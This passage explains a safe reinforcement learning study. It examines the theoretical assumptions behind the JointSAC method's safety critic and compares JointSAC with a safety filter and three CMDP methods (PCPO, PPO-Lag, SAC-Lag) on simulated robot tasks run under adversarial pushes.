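The second is that the safety critic must give a negative score to every action that could take the system out of the safe set, even if only under the most harmful disturbance. The critic's equation uses discounting and averages over random outcomes, and earlier sections explained that either can make a doomed state look safe. The theorem assumes that neither causes this error.

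Neural networks weaken the result further, since an error in either critic can let the policy leave the safe set. The researchers acknowledge this and add that a very large K can make training unstable. In their neural version, JointSAC, they chose K by trial for each task, using values between 200 and 1,200. For a balancing pendulum with a reward of 1 per step, they used 200, which meets the bound only if δ is above 0.5. JointSAC's safety critic also learns only twice as fast as its joint critic, whereas the proof needs the ratio between their speeds to grow without limit.

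### JointSAC and the safety filter

The researchers tested JointSAC on 11 simulated tasks. In three of them the robot had to stay upright, and in eight it also had to keep to a speed limit. A trained adversary pushed the robot's body throughout. They trained each method five times and tested each run for 300 episodes. They compared JointSAC with a safety filter and three CMDP methods: PCPO, which moves each updated policy back towards the constraint, and PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag, which use a multiplier. The table covers five of the tasks, and its last two columns show whichever CMDP method earned the most reward. The cost is the average number of unsafe steps per episode.

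| Task | JointSAC: return | JointSAC: cost | Filter: return | Filter: cost | Best CMDP return | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 | 0.03 | 1,170 | 0.00 | 1,374 (PCPO) | 0.00 |
| Walker | 2,870 | 0.00 | 973 | 0.00 | 3,963 (PPO-Lag) | 0.25 |
| Ant, speed limit | 941 | 0.00 | 674 | 0.05 | 1,252 (SAC-Lag) | 0.12 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 1,783 | 0.00 | 986 | 0.01 | 2,256 (SAC-Lag) | 0.15 |
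| Walker, speed limit | 1,842 | 0.01 | 547 | 0.35 | 1,583 (PPO-Lag) | 1.56 |

JointSAC's highest average cost was 0.03, on Hopper, a task in which a one-legged robot hops forwards. A fall ends the episode, so this is about three falls in every 100 episodes. That is a low rate for a robot under attack, but the filter and PCPO had an average cost of 0.00.

Some CMDP methods got higher returns than JointSAC by allowing violations. On the walker task without a speed limit, PPO-Lag's return was 38% higher, but its average cost was 0.25. A designer might accept a cost like that for breaking a speed limit, but probably not for falling.

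JointSAC earned more than the filter on every task except the pendulum, where both had almost the maximum return. On Hopper it earned nearly three times as much. This doesn't contradict the theorem that a perfect filter need not lower the best safe return, because the theorem is about a task policy trained through the filter. The paper's appendix describes the filter as working with any "safety-oblivious" task policy and stepping in when that policy proposes an unsafe action, but doesn't mention training the policy through the filter. The filter was also learned, so it wasn't perfect.

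The result agrees with the tests of *FAITH*, where adding a filter only after training also lowered the return. The returns with the filter also suggest that it constantly interrupted the robots. Hopper and Walker normally give a reward of 1 per step for staying upright, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a return of around 1,000 is about what a robot would get by standing still.

In theory, joint training and training through a perfect filter lead to the same best safe return. To find out which comes closer in practice, someone would have to train a task policy through the filter, under the same pushes, and compare it with JointSAC.
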